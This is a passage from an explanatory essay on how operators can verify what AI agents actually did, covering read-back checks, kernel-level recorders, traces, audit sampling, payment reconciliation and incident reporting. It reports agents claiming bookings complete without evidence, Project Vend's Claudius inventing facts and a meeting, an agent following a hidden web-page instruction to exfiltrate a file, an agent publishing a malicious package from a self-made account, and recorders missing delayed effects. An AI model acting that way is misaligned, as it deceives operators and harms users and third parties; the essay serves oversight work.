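| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but its p-values are below 0.05 in only four of the six. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out operation identifiers, whereas the strongest models in Li's tests usually checked before retrying.

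At the high fault level, every customer run with the wrapper was counted as a success, yet 20% of those runs had a duplicate effect, even though the job allows only one welcome message. This may be because the condition printed in the paper for this job checks the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages. If so, the experiment is an example of the incomplete conditions that the paper warns about.

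A separate set of runs, on the customer job at the medium level, compared checking with retrying. Agents that always retried succeeded about 58% of the time. Agents that checked and never retried succeeded 80% of the time, and agents that checked first and retried if necessary succeeded 72% of the time. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but most of the benefit evidently came from checking.

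Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, found that verification helped across three model families. Wang kept the task, fault and model the same and changed only what the tool's interface offered. Adding verification cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, although the size of the benefit depended strongly on the model. Wang also allows for cases where doing nothing is right. If a user asks an agent to update a record only if nobody else has changed it, and somebody has, the agent should stop. A check that looks only for the update would count stopping as a failure.

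The check must also query the right system. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a flight booking complete without evidence from the booking page. The agent then created two real Google Calendar events, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". A read-back check on the calendar would have passed, because both events existed. Only a query to the booking system could have exposed the problem.

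A read-back check can detect a missing, partial or wrong effect in the record it queries, but not a side effect elsewhere or a refund that a bank returns the following week. It will detect a second refund only if it counts refunds, because a search for "a refund of 120 euros" also succeeds when there are two.

### What if the verifier is wrong?

Verifiers are software, and they have faults of their own. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades agents working in applications whose data changes during the task, and tests it on deliberately corrupted records of runs. The system accepted none of the 26 corrupted runs inspired by its designers' written rules. It caught 25 of another 39 that came from an external source, while simple log checks caught 4 of those 39.

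The checker missed 14 of the 39 corruptions, even though its makers had built it with unusual care. The 64% catch rate depends on how the corruptions were designed, and it is weak evidence about an ordinary shop's verifier. But a shop could test its own verifier the same way, by planting known errors in a copy of its database, such as a wrong amount or a refund on the wrong order, and counting how many its checks find.

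A harder version of the objection is that if the agent misunderstood the task, a check it writes for itself will probably contain the same misunderstanding. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet. The first checks looked for the expected labels and headers, which were there. Only a later version read the expense and revenue cells, which made it possible to test the totals. Producing more spreadsheets under the first checks would not have helped.

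Their experiments suggest how much an independent source helps. On 600 business tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer support, their method passed 37.0% when a second copy of the model could use tools to inspect the results in the affected system and 34.3% when it could not, a gain of 2.7 points. A rival method passed 42.6% when it received the benchmark's real scores and 31.8% when it judged its own attempts, a gain of 10.8 points. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but I would expect accurate outside feedback to help more than inspection in most settings, because the benchmark's scorer doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of the task, which may be wrong.

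Asking the agent to check is also less reliable than having software do it. In one of Kadu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the model had read it. It succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts with no help, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the source, and 15 of 16 when the confirmation page displayed the current location. On an insurance task, the same model checked again without prompting and got all ten right, so its behavior on one task does not reliably predict its behavior on another.

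### Recording by the operating system and network

A read-back check detects only the effects that somebody thought to check for. Recording at the operating-system level can also capture effects that nobody expected, and it doesn't depend on the agent's report of what it did.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever chosen events occur. AgentSight copies the messages between the agent and its model at the point where the computer decrypts them. It also logs the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. To link an event to a model's reply, it uses three clues:

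- whether the agent's process, or a program descended from it, caused the event
- whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the event.

In one test, a coding agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the chain of events from the web page to the outgoing connection.

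AgentSight can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent sets up a nightly job that deletes old orders, and then stops. Hours later, the computer's scheduler starts the job. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter drops the deletion, and the time window has long since closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labeling each exchange with the model. The label passes to the programs the agent starts, the files they write, and any program that later opens or runs those files. The nightly deletion would then carry the label of the request that led to it.

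Bao and colleagues staged two delayed attacks, one through a scheduled task and one through an instruction file that a later session read, and AgentLoupe traced both. They have not measured how often it assigns labels wrongly in ordinary use. If labels spread too freely, almost everything on the machine eventually appears to come from the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each independent prompt and linking it to the old one.

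*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows effects through files, but it records only programs and files and does not read the prompts. Its marks are deliberately broad. When a program that the agent started ends, its parent inherits the mark even if no data passed between them, so a mark is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

The cost in running time is low for all of these systems.

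| Recorder | Added running time | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| AgentSight, measured by its makers | 0.4% to 4.9% | Three coding tasks, three runs each |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 1.7% to 4.5% | Three coding tasks, five runs each |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5% to 8.0% | The same three tasks |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% | Workloads on two types of processor |
| AgentSpy | No significant difference | Twelve comparisons, ten runs per condition |

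The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Bühler and colleagues point out that the agent's own running time varied so much that ten runs could reveal only a large slowdown.

Storage is a more serious objection than speed. OpenAI's 50 petabytes show how much storage it takes to keep everything and read it later. These recorders therefore filter at the source. AgentSight keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, and in the hidden-instruction test it merged 521 events into 37. AgentSpy omits frequent calls that name no file, program or host, such as those that manage memory. Even so, six coding agents working together left 3,153 events after merging. Filtering also means that discarded events can't be found later, and the filter that keeps AgentSight's volume down discards the nightly deletion. A reasonable compromise might be to keep full detail for a few days, and a short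 list of changed files and outside connections for much longer.

Some changes become harmful only after the recording stops. When Bühler and colleagues ran an agent with malicious instructions, their rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. In all four missed attacks, a script added a hostile address to a project's code-sharing settings, inside a folder that the agent was allowed to edit, and nothing was sent to that address during the run.

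The recording also covers only what happens on the agent's machine. Bühler and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's disclosures in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site solely to get a web address it could cite. No log on the agent's machine would show who opened the page afterwards. For a coding agent whose work consists of local files, the system record comes close to capturing the end state, but for the refund, it mostly confirms that the shop's server contacted the payment company.

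### Traces that carry an identifier

To learn what happened beyond its own machine, the shop has to match its records with the payment company's. Engineers commonly use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, to follow a request from one program to the next. It organises records into traces. Each trace covers one job and is made up of spans, which each describe one timed step. If a program passes the trace's identifier along with its request, the next program can add its own spans to the same trace.

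Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, explain that for agents, each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span. In the IBM system they describe, each agent still writes its own log, so following a request means joining several logs. Passing the request's identifier from agent to agent would remove that step. Anthropic has a similar problem with its customers' requests, but IBM can fix its own because it controls all the agents involved.

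With the refund, an identifier could work like this:

1. The shop's program opens a trace with the identifier T-71.
2. It records the model call and the refund tool call as spans of T-71.
3. The payment company returns its own identifier for the refund, R-204, and the program stores it on the tool span.
4. Nine days later the company notifies the shop that R-204 has failed.
5. The shop looks up R-204, finds T-71 and opens the transcript.

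The shop could also send T-71 to the payment company, but that helps only if the company stores it and includes it in later notices. Between two businesses, the receiving system's own identifier is usually the more reliable link.

The trace adds little information about the outcome. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model-call span as a call that generates a response or requests a tool call. The tool's reply appears in the recorded messages, as "rainy, 57°F" does in the standard's weather example. For the refund, that reply would be "accepted", as in the transcript. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording the model's output messages optional, so a trace may hold less than the transcript.

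The evaluation result appears to be the closest thing to an outcome field in the conventions. The database company Greptime (2026) dates it to version 1.38. It has a label, such as "pass", "fail", "correct" or "incorrect", and a numerical score. An evaluator could enter the same "pass" after querying the bank or after reading the agent's closing message. The fields may still change, since the model-call conventions have the status "Development" and OpenTelemetry has moved the generative AI attributes to a separate repository.

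A dedicated outcome field would not solve the problem by itself. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) includes an "outcome" event in its monitoring scheme for agents, but its benchmark runs fill in that event by comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one. A live refund has no known correct answer to compare against. An operator that adds its own outcome field should at least record the status, the system that supplied it and the date of the query.

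### Signals that arrive late

Some evidence exists only after other people react, such as when a bank returns a refund, a customer complains, or an employee reopens a ticket that the agent had closed. Each reaction can be informative once the shop has linked it to the original action, but it can also mislead.

| Late signal | What links it to the action | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The bank returns a refund | Refund identifier | The customer may have closed her account |
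| A customer complains | Order number | The refund may have worked without her noticing |
| Someone reopens a ticket | Ticket number | The customer may have a new question |
| An employee reverses a change | The record's edit history | The customer may have changed her mind |

A customer complaint can be evidence of a problem without showing which agent run caused it. For example, a customer might write only that "about 120 euros" is missing, with no order number, when the shop made 30 refunds of that size last week.

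Recent actions also look better than they are because some of their failures haven't been reported yet. Suppose the shop has found that it hears about 60% of the refund failures it will ever hear about within ten days. If it has heard of 12 failures among refunds that are exactly ten days old, it should expect 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. A manager who compares those 12 with the full count for an older batch might conclude that the agent has improved.

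A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a payment was correct. A customer who never receives her 120 euros will probably write to the shop, but one who receives 240 may not. Complaint counts therefore tend to miss errors in the customer's favour, which the shop is more likely to find by comparing its records with its bank statement.

This matching works only if the shop still has its record of the run. Companies delete old traces to save storage, and the IBM system includes an agent that recommends which ones to drop. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days, it can't match a complaint on day 40 to a run. Keeping only the run's identifier, the refund's identifier and the date would take very little space and preserve the link, though not the full transcript.

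### How to audit a sample

Unlike late signals, which depend on someone speaking up, an audit investigates selected actions whether or not anyone has complained. For each one, the auditor reads the payment record, the order and any correspondence, then decides whether the action did what it should have.

In an invented case, an operator's agents took 8,000 irreversible actions in a quarter. An auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no fault. If a share *p* of all the actions were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

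*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The fault rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 80 actions, at 95% confidence. The true number may well be zero, but if it were above 80, a sample of this size would have included at least one fault more than 95% of the time. The rule of three gives this upper limit as roughly 3/*n* after *n* checks without a fault. A single fault among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or some 125 actions. Lowering it to 8 actions would require checking about 2,500 of the 8,000 and finding no faults.

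The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor caught only 64% of them, as Kadu and colleagues' checker did on the external set, up to about 1.6% of actions could still be faulty after a clean sample, again close to 125 actions. Planting a few known faults among the 300 sampled actions would therefore be a good way to check how many the auditor catches.

An auditor who samples at random mostly checks actions that were probably fine. Suppose 500 of the 8,000 actions are riskier, perhaps because the amount was large or a request timed out, and the auditor checks 200 of those and 100 of the rest. The table includes the true number of faults, which the auditor doesn't know.

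| Group | Actions | True faults | Checked | Faults found on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Riskier | 500 | 30 | 200 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 7,500 | 15 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8,000 | 45 | 300 | 12.2 |

A random sample of 300 would contain 1.7 faults on average, and 18% of such samples would contain none. Sampling by risk finds about seven times as many faults with the same work, which is valuable if the aim is to repair faults and learn their causes.

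The price is a biased rate. Finding 12 faults in 300 checks suggests a fault rate of 4%, when the true rate is below 0.6%. The auditor can correct for this by weighting. Each riskier action that she checked stands for 2.5 actions, and each ordinary one stands for 75. On average this gives the right total:

12 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 75 = 45.

The estimate from any single audit can be far from the true number, though. If she finds 12 riskier faults and no ordinary ones, her estimate is 30, but one ordinary fault would raise it to 105. An operator that needs both a list of faults and a reliable estimate of their rate should probably draw two samples, one by risk and one at random.

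Weighting can't correct for a group that nobody samples, so the choice of risk score matters. If a model assigns scores by reading transcripts, a refund that failed only at the bank will look ordinary and fall into the group the auditor checks least, even though outcome telemetry is supposed to find such faults. Timeouts and "unknown" answers from read-back checks are a better basis for the score because they mark where the transcript is known to be incomplete.

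## How can outcomes be checked in bank accounts and physical equipment?

An auditor can check whether an agent paid a supplier by reading the bank statement. If the agent was supposed to heat a sample to 37 °C, she can look at a thermometer. Both sources are outside the agent's software, which usually makes them better evidence than a tool's reply. But a bank can reverse a payment months later, and thermometers become less accurate over time.

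### When is a payment final?

Suppose an agent buys a 250-euro office chair with a company card. The payment can go through four stages, though most payments never reach the last.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The buyer's bank has approved the purchase and set aside 250 euros | The seller may never collect the money, and the approval then lapses |
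| Captured | The seller has asked for the money | The seller can still cancel or refund the sale |
| Settled | The money has moved between the banks, often within a few business days | The seller can refund it, or the buyer can dispute it |
| Disputed | The buyer has told her bank that the charge is wrong, and the bank has usually taken the money back for now | The seller can contest the dispute, and either side can win |

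A "succeeded" result from a payment tool might mean any of the first three. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for a dispute, and if goods never arrive, the period can start on the expected delivery date. If the agent orders the chair in January for delivery in mid-March, the buyer could open a dispute as late as July. The seller's reply and the bank's decision can then take several more weeks.

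A bank transfer that the buyer sends is usually hard to reverse once it has settled, so its status becomes reliable sooner, but money sent to the wrong account is harder to get back. With a direct debit, the seller collects the money. Under the euro area's main scheme, a consumer can reclaim the payment within eight weeks without giving a reason, and within 13 months if she never authorised it.

The operator's database can record each payment as a list of dated events, such as "authorised 3 March, captured 5 March, settled 7 March, disputed 20 May", instead of a single "paid" field.

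### Reconciling five payments

Reconciliation compares the agent's record of its actions with an independent record. In an invented example, an agent reports paying five invoices, and a bookkeeper compares the agent's list with the bank statement.

| Invoice | Agent's record | Bank statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| 301 | 400 | 400 |
| 302 | 250 | 250 and 250 |
| 303 | 180 | 180 |
| 304 | 250 | none |
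| 305 | 620 | 620 |
| Total | 1,700 | 1,700 |

The agent seems to have paid invoice 302 twice and never paid invoice 304. Each record contains five payments totaling 1,700 euros, so comparing the totals would not reveal the problem. Matching payments by amount would also miss it, because each record contains two payments of 250 euros. The bookkeeper can see the problem only because the agent put an invoice number in each payment's reference.

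Even then, she should check where the money went. If the second 250 euros went to the supplier of invoice 304, the agent only mistyped the reference.

A missing payment may also be late, since a transfer ordered on Friday evening might not appear until the following week. The bookkeeper should mark it as outstanding and check again later, because paying again immediately could create a duplicate, as with the slow requests in Li's tests.

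Card sales are harder to reconcile because the payment company often combines them into one deposit. If a shop makes 1,310 euros of sales, refunds 120 euros and owes 20 euros in fees, its bank statement shows a deposit of 1,170 euros. The shop needs the payment company's breakdown to match individual sales to the deposit. If the agent sent the 120-euro refund to the wrong customer, the deposit would still be 1,170 euros.

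Reconciliation also misses errors that are the same in both records. Suppose the agent misread invoice 305 as 620 euros instead of 260, then recorded and paid 620. The two records would agree. Many companies guard against this with a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice before anyone pays. The three documents normally come from different people, and the record of what arrived depends on somebody having seen the goods.

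### What agent payment protocols record

A bank statement doesn't show what the user asked the agent to buy. Several payment protocols from 2025 and 2026 are designed to record this.

Google introduced AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, in 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of permission. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. According to the payments company Eco, a Payment Mandate can set a budget, a list of allowed payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases.

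For the office chair, the process might look like this:

1. The user signs a mandate that allows up to 300 euros at any of three furniture shops before the end of March.
2. The agent chooses a chair and presents the mandate to the shop.
3. The shop accepts or rejects the order and returns a Checkout Receipt.
4. The shop's payment processor returns a signed Payment Receipt to the agent, to the service that holds the user's payment details and, where applicable, to the card network.

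AP2 therefore reports some outcomes back. A signed Payment Receipt is much better evidence than the word "accepted", because the agent can't alter it without invalidating the signature and other parties have copies. But a receipt can't record a dispute opened after it was issued, or show whether the goods arrived intact. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence in such a dispute, which someone else has to decide.

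The mandates can also help the buyer's bank. According to PayPal's description of an earlier version of AP2, the Payment Mandate accompanies the authorisation request, so the bank and the card network can see that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. This would be an improvement, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined gave websites no stable way to recognise them.

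One of AP2's stated principles is to rely on proof of what the user intended instead of interpreting a model's output. But that proof depends on the user checking what she signs. If an agent misunderstands a request and a hurried user signs a mandate containing the mistake, the records will show that she authorised the wrong purchase.

The card networks' schemes also concentrate on identity and permission. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent's live purchase of a cup of coffee, during which Mastercard's system recorded what the customer had authorised. Mastercard's product for businesses, Agent Pay for Machines, enforces spending limits at the point of payment and creates an auditable record of each transaction. Neither kind of record can establish whether the buyer received the purchase.

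Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also working on common standards for identifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each network will keep its own risk controls.

The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* reports that Mastercard is testing a score in the United States that estimates how likely it is that an unidentified agent started a transaction. The score is meant to help banks approve legitimate purchases. Mastercard also sees disputes, so if it could reliably tell which payments came from agents, it could compare their dispute rate with that of ordinary purchases, across many models and operators.

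### An agent that ran a shop

A business's accounts can reveal patterns that are hard to see in individual payments. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

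The shop's net value fell over the month, although many of Claudius's messages look like good service when read one at a time. Claudius tracked down Dutch chocolate milk, gave discount codes to people who asked, and quoted prices for tungsten cubes. The steepest drop in value came when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without doing any research, and a customer reading the quote could not see the loss.

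The accounts didn't show every bad decision. Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Because the sale never happened, the accounts would not include the missed profit of up to $85.

Claudius also invented facts, and for a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. The instruction would look ordinary in a chat, but comparing stock with payments received could expose the error, since goods would leave the fridge without money reaching the shop's real account.

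Claudius's notes would have been a poor basis for such a comparison, because an auditor would only have been checking Claudius's messages against something else Claudius had written. Claudius used the notes to store balances and cash-flow projections, since the full history was too long for the model to process at once. The notes also came to include a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

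In December 2025, Anthropic published results from a second phase. It had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and given Claudius a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

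The accounts can show that the shop did better, but not why, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and its employees were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

One of the changes was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue entirely, so tracking only discounts would have made the change look like a success. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

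Cash's reports had errors too. One message listed revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 remaining. The correct difference is $12,350.80. A reader can find the $63.55 discrepancy from the message alone, but would need the sales records to learn which figure is wrong.

Even perfect accounts would not have revealed one of the more serious mistakes, because the bank would have recorded an illegal contract's payments like any others. The two agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

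### Why isn't a device's acknowledgment enough?

Physical equipment has no bank statement, so someone has to measure the outcome. If an agent sets a laboratory incubator to 37 °C, it could receive four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. The incubator's software replies "OK", so the command arrived.
2. The temperature setting reads 37, so the incubator has stored the number.
3. The incubator's own thermometer reads 37, so the air near it is probably at that temperature.
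4. A separate thermometer in the sample reads 37.

Only the last is direct evidence about the sample. A sample can take an hour to warm up after the air around it reaches 37 °C.

As with payments, a missing reply from physical equipment doesn't show whether the command was carried out. Synapticon's *Class MotionMasterReqResClient*, a reference page for motor-control software, warns programmers not to treat a timeout as a failure. If an agent tells a robot arm to move forward 10 cm, gets a timeout and repeats the command, the arm may move 20 cm. Repeating a command to move to a specific position is safer.

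An independent sensor can find faults that nobody was looking for. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes physicists who used strontium atoms to measure the noise in a very stable laser. In one test the laser seemed to be running correctly, but the atoms revealed a spike in the noise. Someone had accidentally switched off a device that protected part of the laser from vibration.

Sensors can fail as well. They can drift out of calibration, get dirty, stick at an old value, or sit in the wrong place and measure something else accurately. Adding more tests also creates more false alarms. Creare's *Functional Specification* describes an optical sensor that watches a laboratory robot dispense liquid and runs 15 fault tests for each well, one of the small cups in a plate. A standard plate has 96 wells, which makes 1,440 tests. If each test independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm,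 the chance of at least one on a faultless plate would be

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 76%.

A laboratory could loosen the thresholds to avoid this, but it would then miss more real faults.

### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. A driver, the software that controls a device, gives the agent simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". It also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver enforces.

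The standard therefore gives an agent a common way to read a device's state. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a rule requiring a separate reading to confirm each change. The full specification may contain one, but it was not yet public on 29 August, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the software company noze.

The early tests provide more evidence about preventing bad actions than about confirming good ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but even if the six were a random sample of possible faults, the system could still miss up to 39% of them, at 95% confidence.

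The closest thing to a study of commanded and measured results is *Holding the Light* (2026), a company account from the quantum computer maker QuEra that has not been peer-reviewed. QuEra's lasers must stay at an exact frequency, and when one is knocked off it, a control system must bring the laser back and lock it there. However, the laser can settle at several nearby frequencies, so restoring the old settings may leave it stable at the wrong one, where it looks locked but the computer can't use it.

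Claude experimented on a test laser and wrote a program to recover it. The program runs without Claude and reports success only if one signal confirms that the laser is locked and a separate measurement confirms that its wavelength is right. In 700 trials with seven kinds of disturbance, the program recovered the laser 695 times and correctly did not report success in the other five.

None of the 695 reports of success was false, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of false claims for disturbances like these. That assumes QuEra could recognise a false claim. If the same wavelength meter guided the program and scored the trials, bad calibration would have caused the same error in both the program's reports and the scoring.

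In QuEra's next test, Claude adjusted 12 settings to reduce the laser's noise, which fell by a factor of five on the measurements Claude was using. A low reading there can be misleading, because a control system pushes the signal from its own sensor towards zero, and so corrects for the sensor's errors too. QuEra therefore compared Claude's settings with a specialist's on an instrument that had played no part in the tuning. The two performed equally well across most of the range, but the specialist's settings had left a source of noise near 220 kHz that his usual instruments didn't show. Claude's settings reduced that noise about a thousandfold.

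Liquids are harder to control because the same command can deliver different amounts. noze reports that the biotechnology company Genentech had Claude adjust a robot's pipetting speed and compared the results with an expert's transfers on the same plate. After tuning, the typical error was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for a protein solution, about 11 times as large. Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 dispenses of four liquids, and predictions based on those measurements were about 12% more accurate than the manufacturer's specification.

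Genentech also found that bubbles in a protein solution affect several sensors at once. They change how much liquid the robot draws up, cause errors in the liquid-level sensors and distort the final optical reading. Claude at first retried in the same well, which made more bubbles. Someone had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less.

### Who can change the second record?

In both settings, the most useful evidence came from a record that someone else kept and the agent couldn't write to. The bank writes the bank statement, and Claude couldn't adjust the instrument that QuEra used for its final comparison.

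An operator can lose this advantage without noticing. If someone copies the bank statement into a spreadsheet that the agent can edit, the bookkeeper may end up comparing two versions of the agent's own record. A laboratory has the same problem if the agent can change a thermometer's calibration through the driver that controls the incubator. Even an honest agent might "correct" a reading that disagrees with what it expects.

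A second agent is of limited use for checking the first agent's work if both run on the same model. Anthropic found that its agent Seymour Cash shared many of the blind spots of another agent, Claudius, because both ran on the same underlying model.

Suppose an agent's own checks miss 10% of faults and a second record also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time, or for 10 faults in 1,000. If the same conditions cause errors in both, as bubbles can in several sensors, both could miss as many as 100 in 1,000.

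Independent checks on an agent's payments are fairly cheap. The agent can have permission to request payments and read the account, while the bank sends its statement directly to a bookkeeper, who checks it against the original invoices. For an independent check on its measurements, a laboratory has to buy a second instrument and keep it calibrated, so it will probably reserve such checks for results where an error would have serious consequences.

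## What could operators and affected outsiders report back?

A bank statement or a second thermometer helps only if somebody reads it. The first person to notice an agent's mistake may be an outsider, such as the marketplace seller whose account was charged for the 120-euro refund. Her complaint would be useful to the company that trained the model, but it will reach them only if several people pass it on.

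### From a wrong debit to the agent's run

Suppose the agent refunded the wrong order, and the seller lost 120 euros on a sale that had gone well. The developer learns of this only if four things happen:

1. The seller notices the debit and sees that it is wrong.
2. She finds out that an agent ordered the refund, and who operates it.
3. The operator, here the marketplace, confirms the mistake and tells the developer.
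4. The developer finds the run in its own records.

She may not check. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed Claude in their systems, and one debit among hundreds is probably easier to miss than a break-in.

If she does notice, the refund looks the same on her statement whether a person or an agent ordered it. She at least knows the marketplace took the money. An outsider with no dealings with the operator may have no way to tell who was responsible. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package from an account it had opened itself, using a free email provider. Anyone who traced the package to that account would have found no person or company behind it.

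The marketplace has little reason to tell the developer, because it can return the seller's 120 euros, adjust the agent's instructions and close the ticket itself. If it does write to the developer, a date and a description may not be enough to find the run, because the developer can't reliably tell which requests belong together. Anthropic and OpenAI both return an identifier with each API response, so an operator that stores it with the refund's identifier can point to the exact request, as long as the developer still has the data.

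Some cases are lost at each step between the harm and the developer, and these losses multiply. In a hypothetical example, agents take 1,000 harmful actions. Outsiders notice 500 of them and trace 200 to an operator. Operators report 80 to the developer, which finds the run in 60 cases, or 6% of the total. If better labels let outsiders trace 90% of what they notice instead of 40%, and the other rates stayed the same, the developer would find 135 runs, more than twice as many, but still miss 865. Even if each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, the developer would find only 41%.

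An operator that runs read-back checks or reconciles its accounts can skip the first two steps, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to complain.

### Identifiers, logs and a place to complain

Most proposals for repairing the chain start with the second step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes agent identifiers, which are labels on some of an agent's outputs that show an agent is involved. The designer must decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it also identifies the particular agent. A label on a bank transfer, for example, could be visible to the bank, the recipient, or both. Labeling a request between two programs is easy because the label can be a line at the top of the message. Labeling images reliably is harder because people can often remove the labels.

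The label could also lead to an agent card, a file with details such as the agent's user, developer, available tools and previous incidents. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the card and ask the company serving the agent to investigate the agent or shut it down. The seller could likewise quote the identifier when she complains.

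For the last step, the same paper proposes that both the company that serves the agent and the owners of the tools it uses keep activity logs. The tool owners' logs may reveal more about the tools' effects. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because its effects may come late or its user may start a second agent that continues from the first one's memory. Keeping logs that long conflicts with developers' promises to delete business customers' data.

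Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also describe identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which anyone can see but only authorised people can trace to the owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them when somebody has a legal claim.

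Websites' existing ways of telling visitors apart don't work well for agents. The access token that an agent uses to log in is valid at only one service, so websites can't use it to connect the agent's activity across services, or to connect a helper agent with the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

The 2025 paper also lists tools for filing reports, filters against spurious ones, and a way to analyse and answer them in large numbers as requirements for an incident-reporting system. Agents could file reports too. If one company's agent sends harmful instructions to another company's agent, the first company can't see their effects, but the receiving agent might. Reports from affected people and agents may also be the only source of information about agents that run on private computers.

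Filters matter because AI can easily write convincing false reports. The bigger weakness in 2025 was that nobody had to act on reports. Several civil society groups ran public reporting systems for AI incidents, but Chan and colleagues found no mechanism that committed governments or companies to respond.

Identifiers also have drawbacks. Attackers could use them to pick out valuable agents, or steal an identifier and act under its name. If the scheme is voluntary, the operators with the most to hide may leave the identifier off, or they may be the keenest to get a reassuring label. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

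### What companies have adopted

Identifiers have made slow progress, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined didn't publish stable ones. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) had urged governments to support identifiers that name the accountable developer. EU law has a weaker requirement that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, this has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market after that date. A customer learns that she is chatting with a machine, but not which one, and a seller who gets a debit receives no such notice because he isn't chatting with the system.

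Logging has gone further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, requires companies to record the full chain of execution: every agent's actions, its messages to other agents and the changes of state in between. The paper also treats persistent identifiers as a basic control and says they should be specific enough to distinguish two copies of the same agent. But the standard binds only companies that choose to follow it, and its logs cover only the operator's side of an action.

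Public incident databases mostly repeat what is already known. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry on Claude's three break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, with an AI-generated summary and classification based on press articles. Such entries are useful to researchers, but a wrong refund will not appear in the monitor if no journalist writes about it.

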